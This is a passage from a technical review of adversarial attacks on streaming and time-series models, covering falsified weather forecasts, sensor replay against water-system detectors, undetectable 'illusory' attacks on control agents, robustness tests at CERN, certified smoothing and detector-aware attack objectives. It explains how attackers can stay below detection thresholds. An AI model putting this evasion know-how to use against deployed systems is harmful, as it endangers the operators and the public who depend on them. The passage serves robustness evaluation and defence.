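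The researchers tried to create false forecasts of extreme weather for 100 populous places, two days ahead. On average, noise of 0.08% was enough for extreme wind or heat, and less than 0.05% for extreme rain. At the full 0.25%, the attack added 30.7 metres per second to the forecast wind speed, 24.6°C to the temperature or 221 millimetres to 12 hours of rainfall. It could also hide real events, and in a rerun of Hurricane Katrina from 2005, the forecast no longer showed the storm making landfall near New Orleans.

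The attacker in these results alters the finished grid, which takes more write access than a satellite gives. A satellite operator controls only raw observations and would have to know how the weather service combines them with its other data. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the attacker would have to keep up the deception as new forecasts replace old ones.

Timing is also a problem, because the attack chooses the changes to both input states together, using both in full. In real time, the attacker would have to falsify the earlier state 12 hours before the later one existed. They could run GenCast themselves to predict the later state, but the experiments don't measure how much this would weaken the attack.

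### What a sequence lets a defender check

A measurement in a stream has to agree with earlier measurements, other sensors and physical laws, whereas a defender who receives a single photograph has no earlier one to compare it with.

If a water tank has a base of 50 square metres, an inflow of 100 cubic metres per hour and an outflow of 60, its level must rise by 0.8 metres per hour. An attacker who freezes the level reading creates a mismatch with the flow meters, and can only remove it by changing their readings too. But real checks have to tolerate measurement errors. If the flow meters might be wrong by 2 cubic metres per hour, the attacker can make the level reading drift from the true level by 4 centimetres per hour without failing the check, which adds up to almost a metre in a day.

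Weather services use similar checks on whether observations agree across time and space and lie close to the expected value. Imgrund and colleagues consider these too coarse for their attack, so they calculated how well a statistical test would do if the defender knew the exact amount of natural noise. When independent errors add up, so do their variances. If the natural error has standard deviation σ and the attacker adds noise of σ/10, the total is

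$$\sqrt{\sigma^2+(\sigma/10)^2}\approx1.005\,\sigma,$$

an increase of only 0.5%. At the noise levels needed for extreme forecasts, the test would detect about 3% of the attacks on wind and temperature and 0.2% of those on rain.

Imgrund and colleagues call this a best case for the defender, but the test measures only the variance. Even if the variance of the attacker's carefully chosen changes is tiny, they could form patterns across the map that natural errors rarely form. A test for such patterns might do better. People may also notice something wrong in the forecast. When the researchers hid the European heat wave of 2006, the forecast showed 5 to 10°C around the North Sea, which a meteorologist would probably question. They note that the attacker could aim for a more plausible temperature.

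### How detectable can an attack be?

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, give a measure that doesn't depend on choosing one particular test. Their victim is an agent that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts, such as a controller that balances a pole. Let ρ₀ be the probability distribution of everything the victim observes and does without an attack, and ρ_ν the distribution under attack ν. The attacker solves

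$$\min_\nu\;\mathbb E[\text{victim's reward}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\rho_0\,\|\,\rho_\nu)\le\kappa .$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If it is zero, the distributions are identical and no test on the victim's data can do better than guessing. The limit κ applies to whole sequences, so an attack can exceed it even if each observation looks normal by itself.

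In their simplest example, the environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 or in state B with probability 2/3, and the victim chooses an action based on the state it observes. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces the victim's average reward from 1 to 0. But the victim then observes A two thirds of the time instead of one third. Each observation of A doubles the odds that someone is interfering, and each observation of B halves them. After 20 rounds, doublings outnumber halvings by about 6.7 on average, which raises the odds roughly a hundredfold.

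A more careful attacker always lies in state A but only half the time in state B. The victim then observes A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack. The victim can't detect the attack however many rounds it plays, but its reward falls only to 1/6.

For longer tasks, the "perfect" version of the attack shows the victim a false starting point and then simulates what would follow from it, given the victim's real actions, so the victim's observations are false but consistent. Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained a less strict version that tolerates small inconsistencies, and compared both with SA-MDP, an existing attack that doesn't account for detection. Each cell gives the victim's reward and the percentage of episodes that a learned detector flagged.

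| Task | No attack | SA-MDP | Less strict version | Perfect version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

At least for the perfect version, avoiding detection reduced the damage only slightly in CartPole but removed most of it in Hopper. That version also had a perturbation budget five times as large as the others. The 0% alarm rate for HalfCheetah is itself suspicious. With a false alarm rate of 3%, 200 normal episodes would produce no alarms only about 0.2% of the time, so a defender who tracked the alarm rate could notice that the data had become too regular.

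Ten people also watched short clips of two of the tasks. They marked 34% of the normal clips as suspicious, 32% of those under the less strict attack and 81% of those under SA-MDP. The sample is too small to show that people can't detect the less strict attack, but it does show that this attack is much less obvious than SA-MDP.

To stay hidden in this way, the attacker must know the true state of the environment and the rules for how it changes, see the victim's actions, and sample the victim's behaviour in advance. They also need write access to everything the victim observes, because a camera they didn't control would show that the pole had fallen.

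Erba and colleagues' full replay is a crude version of the same idea that needs no model of the plant, but they assume that the central system only receives data and sends no commands. If an operator closed a valve as a test, yesterday's recording wouldn't show the effect, but Franzmeyer and colleagues' attacker could calculate the reading the operator expects.

### Do real attackers work this way?

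Many security researchers doubt that attackers outside the laboratory have this much access, or need it. In *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues brought together academics and practitioners to examine the gap between research and practice. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they couldn't identify anyone who had computed gradients to craft a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to models that monitor network traffic. It argues that intruders don't have these models' weights, that outsiders can't normally query them, and that the features of network traffic constrain one another. It also argues that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical, and that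 most defences against gradient attacks achieve too little to justify the resources they need.

Query attacks may also look stronger in papers than they are in practice. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested them on commercial cloud image classifiers and found them less effective than published success rates of over 95% suggest.

The water and weather cases support different sides of this dispute. An attacker who controls every sensor in a water system gains nothing from studying the detector, because replaying recorded readings already evades it. But real attackers can have white-box access to weather models whose weights are published.

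Erba and colleagues, Goldblum and colleagues, and Imgrund and colleagues document no malicious attacks that used adversarial perturbations against a deployed streaming model. The closest precedents they mention are spoofing and Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged nuclear centrifuges while sending false sensor readings to the plant's monitoring system. Neither required attacking a neural network. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews allegedly real cases of adversarial machine learning more broadly, mostly from the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS. It notes that academics carried out some of the attacks without malice, and that others wouldn't have achieved a real attacker's goals.

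A lack of documented cases is weaker evidence that attacks are not happening when victims would struggle to recognise one. Imgrund and colleagues expect that definitively proving a forecast was manipulated would be even harder than detecting the manipulation. Still, attackers have little reason to use a difficult method when they have an easier one.

Defenders of worst-case tests reply that the tests aren't meant to predict what today's attackers will do. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence must also withstand attacks that nobody has developed yet. It examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and circumvented seven. Goldblum and colleagues argue that worst-case tests are useful even without an attacker, because trading firms usually test a model on historical data, which may not contain the conditions under which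 it behaves wildly. An adversarial search can find such conditions before they occur in the market.

This reply justifies running the tests, but a failed test still doesn't show how large the risk is. Even if some perturbation within the budget misleads the model, the danger depends on whether an attacker can compute it in time and write it to the right sensors without being noticed. For the water system, finding this out required testing one controller at a time.

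## How do robustness evaluations account for these assumptions?

Fink and colleagues' robustness test at CERN concerns background radiation, changes in the beam and sensor noise, not an intruder. The researchers use an adversarial attack only to find the most harmful noise of a plausible size. Nobody chooses this noise, so the test needs no assumptions about what an attacker knows or when they know it. "Adversarial" here means worst-case, and the results don't predict how often ordinary noise will cause an error. The study is still relevant to tests with real attackers because it examines which inputs can reach the model.

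### Noise that the beam could produce

The classifier reads two monitors, one beside the crystal and one at the absorber. When the beam fluctuates, both readings move together, while electronic noise affects each monitor separately. The noise model therefore has two parts:

$$\delta_{t,c}=\varepsilon^{\text{com}}_c\,u_t+\varepsilon^{\text{ind}}_c\,v_{t,c},\qquad |u_t|\le1,\;|v_{t,c}|\le1 .$$

Here δ_{t,c} is the change to monitor c at time t. Both monitors share u_t, and each has its own v_{t,c}. In the main test, u_t could reach up to 10% of a monitor's standard deviation within the window, and v_{t,c} up to 2%. The researchers based these limits on normal recordings and consider them a cautious upper bound.

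An ordinary L∞ budget of 12% allows the same maximum change at each monitor, but an attack can also raise one reading by 12% and lower the other by 12%. When the crystal steers particles properly, losses fall at the crystal and rise at the absorber, so an L∞ attack can imitate or erase the pattern the classifier looks for. Under the two-part model, the changes to the two monitors can differ by at most 4%, compared with 24% under the L∞ budget.

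### Inputs that no signal could produce

The CERN software rescales a window to mean zero and standard deviation one, then adds zeros at the start to reach a fixed length of 630 steps. Standard attack libraries perturb this padded input. Fink and colleagues prove that any perturbation budget, however small, then includes inputs that no signal can produce.

A window with the readings (1, 2, 3) becomes (−1.22, 0, 1.22) after rescaling. If an attack then adds 0.1 to the middle value, the mean rises to 0.03, so the result is no longer a possible input, because rescaled windows always have a mean of 0. Rescaling the altered window gives (−1.26, 0.07, 1.19), which is a different input and may no longer fool the network.

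The researchers solve this by treating the rescaling and padding as an extra layer in front of the network. The attack then perturbs the raw signal and computes gradients through the whole pipeline. They compared this attack with several less careful versions of PGD on 296 test windows, using two attack libraries, Foolbox and ART. The table shows robust accuracy, here the share of windows whose label the attack failed to change, first as reported by the library and then after the researchers checked each altered window in the deployed pipeline.

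| Version of the attack | Library | Reported | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct noise model and preprocessing | Foolbox | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Correct noise model and preprocessing | ART | 0.838 | 0.838 |
| Mean and standard deviation frozen at their original values | ART | 0.777 | 0.868 |
| Attack may also alter the padding | ART | 0.716 | 0.919 |
| Naive L∞ attack on the rescaled input | Foolbox | 0.095 | 0.767 |
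| Naive attack, with padding protected and window rescaled again | Foolbox | 0.669 | 0.669 |

The naive attack appeared to change 268 of the 296 labels, but only 69 of these successes passed the check. An evaluator who trusted the library would have concluded that the classifier was almost useless under noise.

A badly specified attack can also make a model look too robust. When the attack could alter the padding, it reported 84 changed labels, of which 24 held up when checked. The correct attack in the same library found 48. The faulty version missed perturbations that would have worked because it concentrated on the padding zeros, which no sensor measures. Checking the results afterwards removes false successes but can't recover the real ones that the attack missed.

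The naive attack's checked result is slightly lower than the correct attack's 0.794, and the last row is lower still. The paper describes its check as covering the padding and each monitor's size limit. If it covers nothing else, some naive examples that passed may move the two monitors in opposite directions by more than the noise model allows. If it covers the full noise model, the correct attack missed many valid perturbations and 0.794 is too high. Either way, 0.794 is only an upper estimate. The two libraries' results also suggest this, since one changed 13 more labels than the other when running the same attack with the same settings.

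### Fine-tuning and a whole scan

Fine-tuning the network on attacked windows made it more robust at every noise level tested:

| Shared and separate noise limits | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| No attack (share of correct labels) | 0.939 | 0.943 |
| 5% and 1% | 0.872 | 0.919 |
| 10% and 2% | 0.794 | 0.862 |
| 20% and 4% | 0.392 | 0.578 |

The largest gain is 18.6 percentage points. Without an attack, the improvement is one more correct window out of 296, which shows only that fine-tuning did no harm. At the main noise level, the attack still changed 41 labels, and Fink and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous alignment remains difficult.

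Operators act on trends, so the researchers also attacked 16 consecutive windows of a recorded scan. They searched for a single perturbation that, applied to every window, would hide the correct crystal angle. The labels changed smoothly from "channeling", the class for a well-aligned crystal, to the class for partial steering, and the rest of the scan looked unchanged. They tested only one scan, so the result shows that such runs of errors are possible but not how common they are.

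The search also worked in hindsight, with all 16 windows available. The paper's appendix describes a harder problem, closer to the one a live attacker faces. Once one altered window is fixed, the attacker can extend the run of errors only by changing the newest measurement. Proving that no such change exists is a robustness verification problem, which existing tools can't easily solve for this pipeline because rescaling each window involves square roots and division.

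### What a certificate assumes

A robustness certificate covers every perturbation in a stated set, so it holds whether the attacker uses gradients, a surrogate model or guesswork. Its assumptions about the attacker are in the definition of the set, which fixes the norm, the size limit and how often the attacker may change each measurement. The certificate gives no guarantee against an attacker who can exceed these limits. It may also understate robustness to a real-time attacker, because the set includes perturbations that only someone with the complete input could choose.

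Many certificates rely on randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input before the model reads it. These certificates make one assumption about the attacker's knowledge, which is that the attacker can't predict the noise. Someone who knew the exact random numbers in advance could tailor a perturbation to them.

Kumar and colleagues use smoothing to certify models with a sliding window. Conventional smoothing combines predictions from up to about a million noisy copies of each input, which is too slow for many streams. Their method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ once and makes a single prediction. At each step the model earns a score between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a correct label. If the attacker's changes have an average L2 size of at most ε per item, and each window contains w items, then the average expected score over the stream falls by at most

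$$w\,\psi(\epsilon),\qquad \psi(\epsilon)=\operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\Big).$$

The error function, erf, rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. The proof has four steps:

1. After smoothing, an altered item and the original look much alike. Changing one item by an amount d can therefore shift the expected score of a window by at most ψ(d).
2. The effects of several altered items in one window add up at worst.
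3. Summed over the stream, each item counts at most w times, once for each window that contains it.
4. The curve of ψ flattens as changes grow, so the bound is largest when the attacker spreads the budget evenly. This gives ψ(ε) for the average item.

The same formula holds if the attacker can alter an item separately in each window, as long as ε is the average size of the alterations across all versions of the item.

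With σ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, ψ(ε) is about 0.10. A model with two items per window loses at most 20 percentage points, while the bound for ten items is over 99 points and guarantees almost nothing. In the main speech experiments, w was 2, but each item was a quarter of a second of sound, or 4,000 samples. If the perturbation is spread evenly, ε = 0.1 means a change of 0.0016 per sample, about 1/250 of the noise that the defence adds. The guarantee depends on grouping the stream into large items, because if every sample counted as an item, the same perturbation would give a meaningless bound of 1,260 points.

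Grouping also affects timing. In Kumar and colleagues' greedy attack, the attacker reads the newest item in full before changing it. An attacker between the microphone and the model could do this by holding back a quarter of a second of sound, but one playing noise into the room could not.

The researchers tested the method on spoken digits and on recognising activities such as walking from motion sensors. The certificates gave useful guarantees for small budgets, and shorter windows gave stronger ones, as the theorem implies. Their attack never pushed a smoothed model below its certified level. The bound hasn't been proven tight, so the true loss may be smaller. However, the bound limits only the average loss relative to the smoothed model's own performance, so a drop of 20 points over an hour could consist of 12 minutes in which every label is wrong.

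### A distance that allows for shifts in time

Under L2 and L∞, a small delay counts as a large change. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) instead certifies anomaly detectors under dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance that may stretch or compress time before comparing two series. DTW matches every point in each series with at least one point in the other. The first points must match each other, as must the last, and the matching may never go backwards in time. DTW uses the matching with the smallest sum of squared differences between matched points, and the distance is the square root of that sum.

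Compare two altered series with the original (0, 0, 1, 0, 0):

| Altered series | L2 distance | DTW distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), the pulse one step later | 1.41 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1.2, 0, 0), the pulse slightly taller | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For the later pulse, DTW matches the second zero of the original with two zeros of the altered series, then the two peaks with each other, and finally the last two zeros of the original with the one remaining zero of the altered series, so every difference is zero.

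When a robustness test limits changes by dynamic time warping (DTW) distance, the attacker can shift events in time while using little or none of the allowed distance. On a stream, an attacker who controls the data feed can delay a pulse, but can make it appear early only by predicting it. DTW treats delays and advances alike, so a DTW certificate also covers changes that a real-time attacker couldn't reliably make.

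The certification method runs the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of a window and takes the median anomaly score. A statistical calculation then gives an L2 distance r within which no change to the window can move the median across the alarm threshold. To convert r into a DTW radius, the method finds the largest change in each reading if it took on a value from up to four steps before or after, then computes the combined L2 size of these changes, R. If r is no larger than R, time shifts alone might move the window outside the safe region, so it gets no certificate.

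If r is larger than R, the paper gives the certified radius as

$$e=\sqrt{M^2+r^2-R^2}-M,$$

where M is the largest movement at a single time step. This appears to be too large. The proof assumes that the attacker's most efficient option is to put all the remaining change on one time step, but spreading it across the steps in proportion to their movements is cheaper. By the triangle inequality, the same argument guarantees only r − R. For 50 readings that can each move by 0.1, R is 0.71. With r = 1, the published formula gives a radius of 0.61 and the corrected one 0.29.

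Some of the reported radii also seem too large. With 1,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, r can't exceed about 2.46σ, even if the detector gives every copy the same verdict. At the default σ of 0.5, this limit is 1.23, and a DTW radius can't be larger than r. Three of the reported maximum radii are above 2.2. The paper's formula for the confidence level shifts the range of a sum by one, which would remove this limit. The paper reports that between 11% and 99.9% of windows received a certificate, depending on the detector and dataset, but these shares also depend on r and may also be too high.

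The researchers also ran a DTW-based attack with a budget of 1.0. The scores are F1, which combines the share of anomalies the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Dataset | No defence, no attack | No defence, attacked | Standard smoothing, attacked | DTW-certified defence, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover (MSL) | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| Servers (SMD) | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
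| Water (NIPS-TS-WATER) | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

Liu, Alpcan and colleagues take these results as evidence that guarantees should use DTW. But computing a certificate for a detector doesn't change its output, so the improvement over standard smoothing must come from other differences, probably the use of the median and a denoising step before detection. On UCR-1, the defended detector does better under attack than the undefended one does without an attack, so the defence seems to improve detection in general.

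### A defence that knows its attackers

Kocal and colleagues designed ReLATE+ for streams that may be under attack. It checks incoming data for signs of an attack, classifies any attack it finds, and then looks up which models performed best under similar attacks on similar data. To detect attacks, it uses Fourier and wavelet transforms to split each series into slow and fast components, and flags series whose components look unlike those of clean training data.

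The researchers tested it with 14 kinds of model, six datasets and seven standard attacks. When every series in a dataset was under attack, the system detected this in 40 of 42 cases. The models it selected had an average attack success rate only 1.9 percentage points higher than that of the most robust models available. Attacks still changed 23.6% of labels on a dataset of recorded speech movements and 42.9% on a dataset of gestures.

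ReLATE+ is about streaming, but its attackers compute their perturbations from complete series. The evaluation also favours the defender, because the attacks target the classifier and ignore the detector, and because the component that recognises attack types was trained on the same seven methods used in the test.

One easy option for an attacker who knew the system would be to make smaller changes. In the experiments, cutting the perturbation budget from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the average detection rate of the wavelet method from over 90% to about 44%, and that of the Fourier method from about 83% to 57%. Smaller changes help the attacker only if they still fool the classifier, so an evaluator should measure detection and misclassification on the same series.

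An attacker can also avoid detection by altering fewer series. ReLATE+ treats a dataset as clean if it flags fewer than 13% of the series. On clean data, it flagged between 4% and 12% of the series in five of the six datasets, and every series in the sixth. Where the false alarm rate is 4%, an attacker could alter 8% of the series and stay below the threshold even if the detector caught every one.

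### Five evaluations compared

The table compares ReLATE+ and the CERN study with three evaluations from earlier sections: GENADA's trained generator, INTARG's timed attack on electricity forecasts, and *Keep the Lights On*, which attacked the forecaster TimesFM.

| Evaluation | Does the attacker see future input? | Do they know the model? | Must a measurement have the same value in every window? | Do they know the defence? | Where is the error measured? |
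|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLATE+, Kocal and colleagues | Yes, the complete series | Fully in six attacks, only its labels in one | One label per series, so no overlap | No | All attacked test series |
| GENADA, Baronov and colleagues | Yes, the complete series | Gradients in preparation only | One label per series, so no overlap | No defence tested | All test series |
| *INTARG* | Not when choosing the steps to attack | Yes | No, it attacks selected inputs one at a time | No defence tested | Attacked steps only |
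| *Keep the Lights On* | No true future values, but the complete input window | Gradients or queries, depending on the attack | No, it attacks input windows one at a time | The attacks compared earlier target only the forecaster | Forecasts from attacked windows |
| CERN, single windows, Fink and colleagues | The complete window | Yes | No | Yes, the attack targets the fine-tuned network | All 296 test windows |
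| CERN, sequence | The whole targeted stretch | Yes | Yes | No defence tested | One recorded scan |

Whether an attack requires knowledge of future input also depends on when the attacker can change each value. By the time a forecaster reads a window of 256 hourly values, all of them have arrived, so an attacker who can still rewrite the whole window, including values more than ten days old, doesn't need to know the future. If the attacker can change each value only as it arrives, they must choose the change to the oldest value before seeing the other 255. An attack computed from the complete window would then require them to know future values.

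The CERN sequence test is the only one in the table that clearly makes overlapping windows agree, and it gives the attacker the whole stretch of data in advance. INTARG's error figures come only from steps that were probably harder to forecast even without an attack. These results therefore can't be ranked against one another, even where they use the same metric.

### Changing one assumption at a time

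An evaluator can find out which assumptions matter by testing one model against a sequence of attackers, each of whom lacks one thing the previous attacker had. The two right-hand columns give made-up robust accuracies for two classifiers, measured by counting the labels that stay unchanged under attack.

| Attacker | What they lack compared with the row above | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
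| Offline white-box | | 30% | 30% |
| Real-time white-box | Future input | 38% | 85% |
| Real-time with a surrogate | The target's weights | 75% | 88% |
| Universal perturbation, computed on the surrogate | Live input | 80% | 90% |
| Random noise of the same size | Any knowledge of models or typical data | 96% | 96% |

The offline test doesn't distinguish between these classifiers. Classifier A's safety depends mainly on keeping its weights secret, because an attacker who has them does almost as well in real time as offline. A leak of classifier B's weights would matter little, but its operator should worry about anyone who can delay the data feed, since a delay lets the attacker see later input.

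The gap between the last two rows measures how much the attacker gains from optimising the perturbation at all. If this gap is small, the model is sensitive to noise in general, and better filtering may help more than a defence against attackers. The 4-point gap between random noise and no attack measures this sensitivity directly.

This interpretation of the gaps holds only if everything else stays the same. All five attackers need the same goal, budget and sensors to write to. The real-time attackers also need the same delay, and the last two must leave the same opening measurements unchanged. Every perturbation must pass through the deployed preprocessing, and an altered measurement must have the same value in every window that contains it. The evaluator should measure error over the whole stream and subtract the error on the same steps without an attack. To estimate uncertainty, they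 should count independent recordings rather than windows, because 16 overlapping windows from one scan are closer to one observation than to 16.

The gap between the first two rows is the hardest to measure. PGD is a natural choice for the offline attacker but can't run in real time, so the second attacker needs a different method, such as the predictive network that Chiquier and colleagues used against speech recognisers. That method may be weaker, which could account for part of the gap. To measure how much future input helps the attacker, the evaluator can train the same attack network twice, once with the complete series and once with only the past.

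If a later attacker beats an earlier one, the earlier attack was too weak. The evaluator should therefore score the offline attacker on the most damaging perturbation from any row for each input. A real-time attacker has to commit before the result is known, so it can't pick the best perturbation for each input. It can only adopt another attacker's whole strategy, which the evaluator should select on separate data.

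Delay, write access and the number of queries need separate tests. Testing four delays and three sets of sensors with all five attackers would take 60 runs. Starting from the real-time white-box attacker and changing one setting at a time would add five runs to the original five, but it would miss cases where two restrictions matter only in combination.

### Attackers who know the defence

By Kerckhoffs' principle, an evaluator should also repeat the sequence for each defence, using attacks designed to defeat it. An old attack may fail only because it was built for a different system, and a real attacker who notices the failure can adapt.

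Against a detector, an attacker who knows how it works can optimise for two things at once:

$$\max_{\delta}\;L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)-\lambda\,s(x+\delta).$$

Here s is the detector's suspicion score, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding an alarm. This should be easy to attempt against ReLATE+, because Fourier and wavelet transforms are weighted sums of the measurements, so gradients can be computed through them. The detector in *Keep the Lights On* compares forecasts from different parts of the input, so s would be the disagreement between those forecasts, and the attacker would look for a perturbation that shifts all of them in the same way.

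Testing each attacker with and without knowledge of the defence shows how much the defence depends on secrecy. If a detector catches 95% of ordinary attacks but only 20% of those built to evade it, most of its protection disappears once someone publishes or steals the design.

A fair test of a smoothed model tells the attacker how the defence works, including the noise distribution, but not the individual noise values. The attacker can then average the gradient over many simulated draws, much as the AdvPulse attack averaged over possible starting times. An attack that uses the gradient from a single draw may fail because that gradient is noisy, which would make the defence look stronger than it is.
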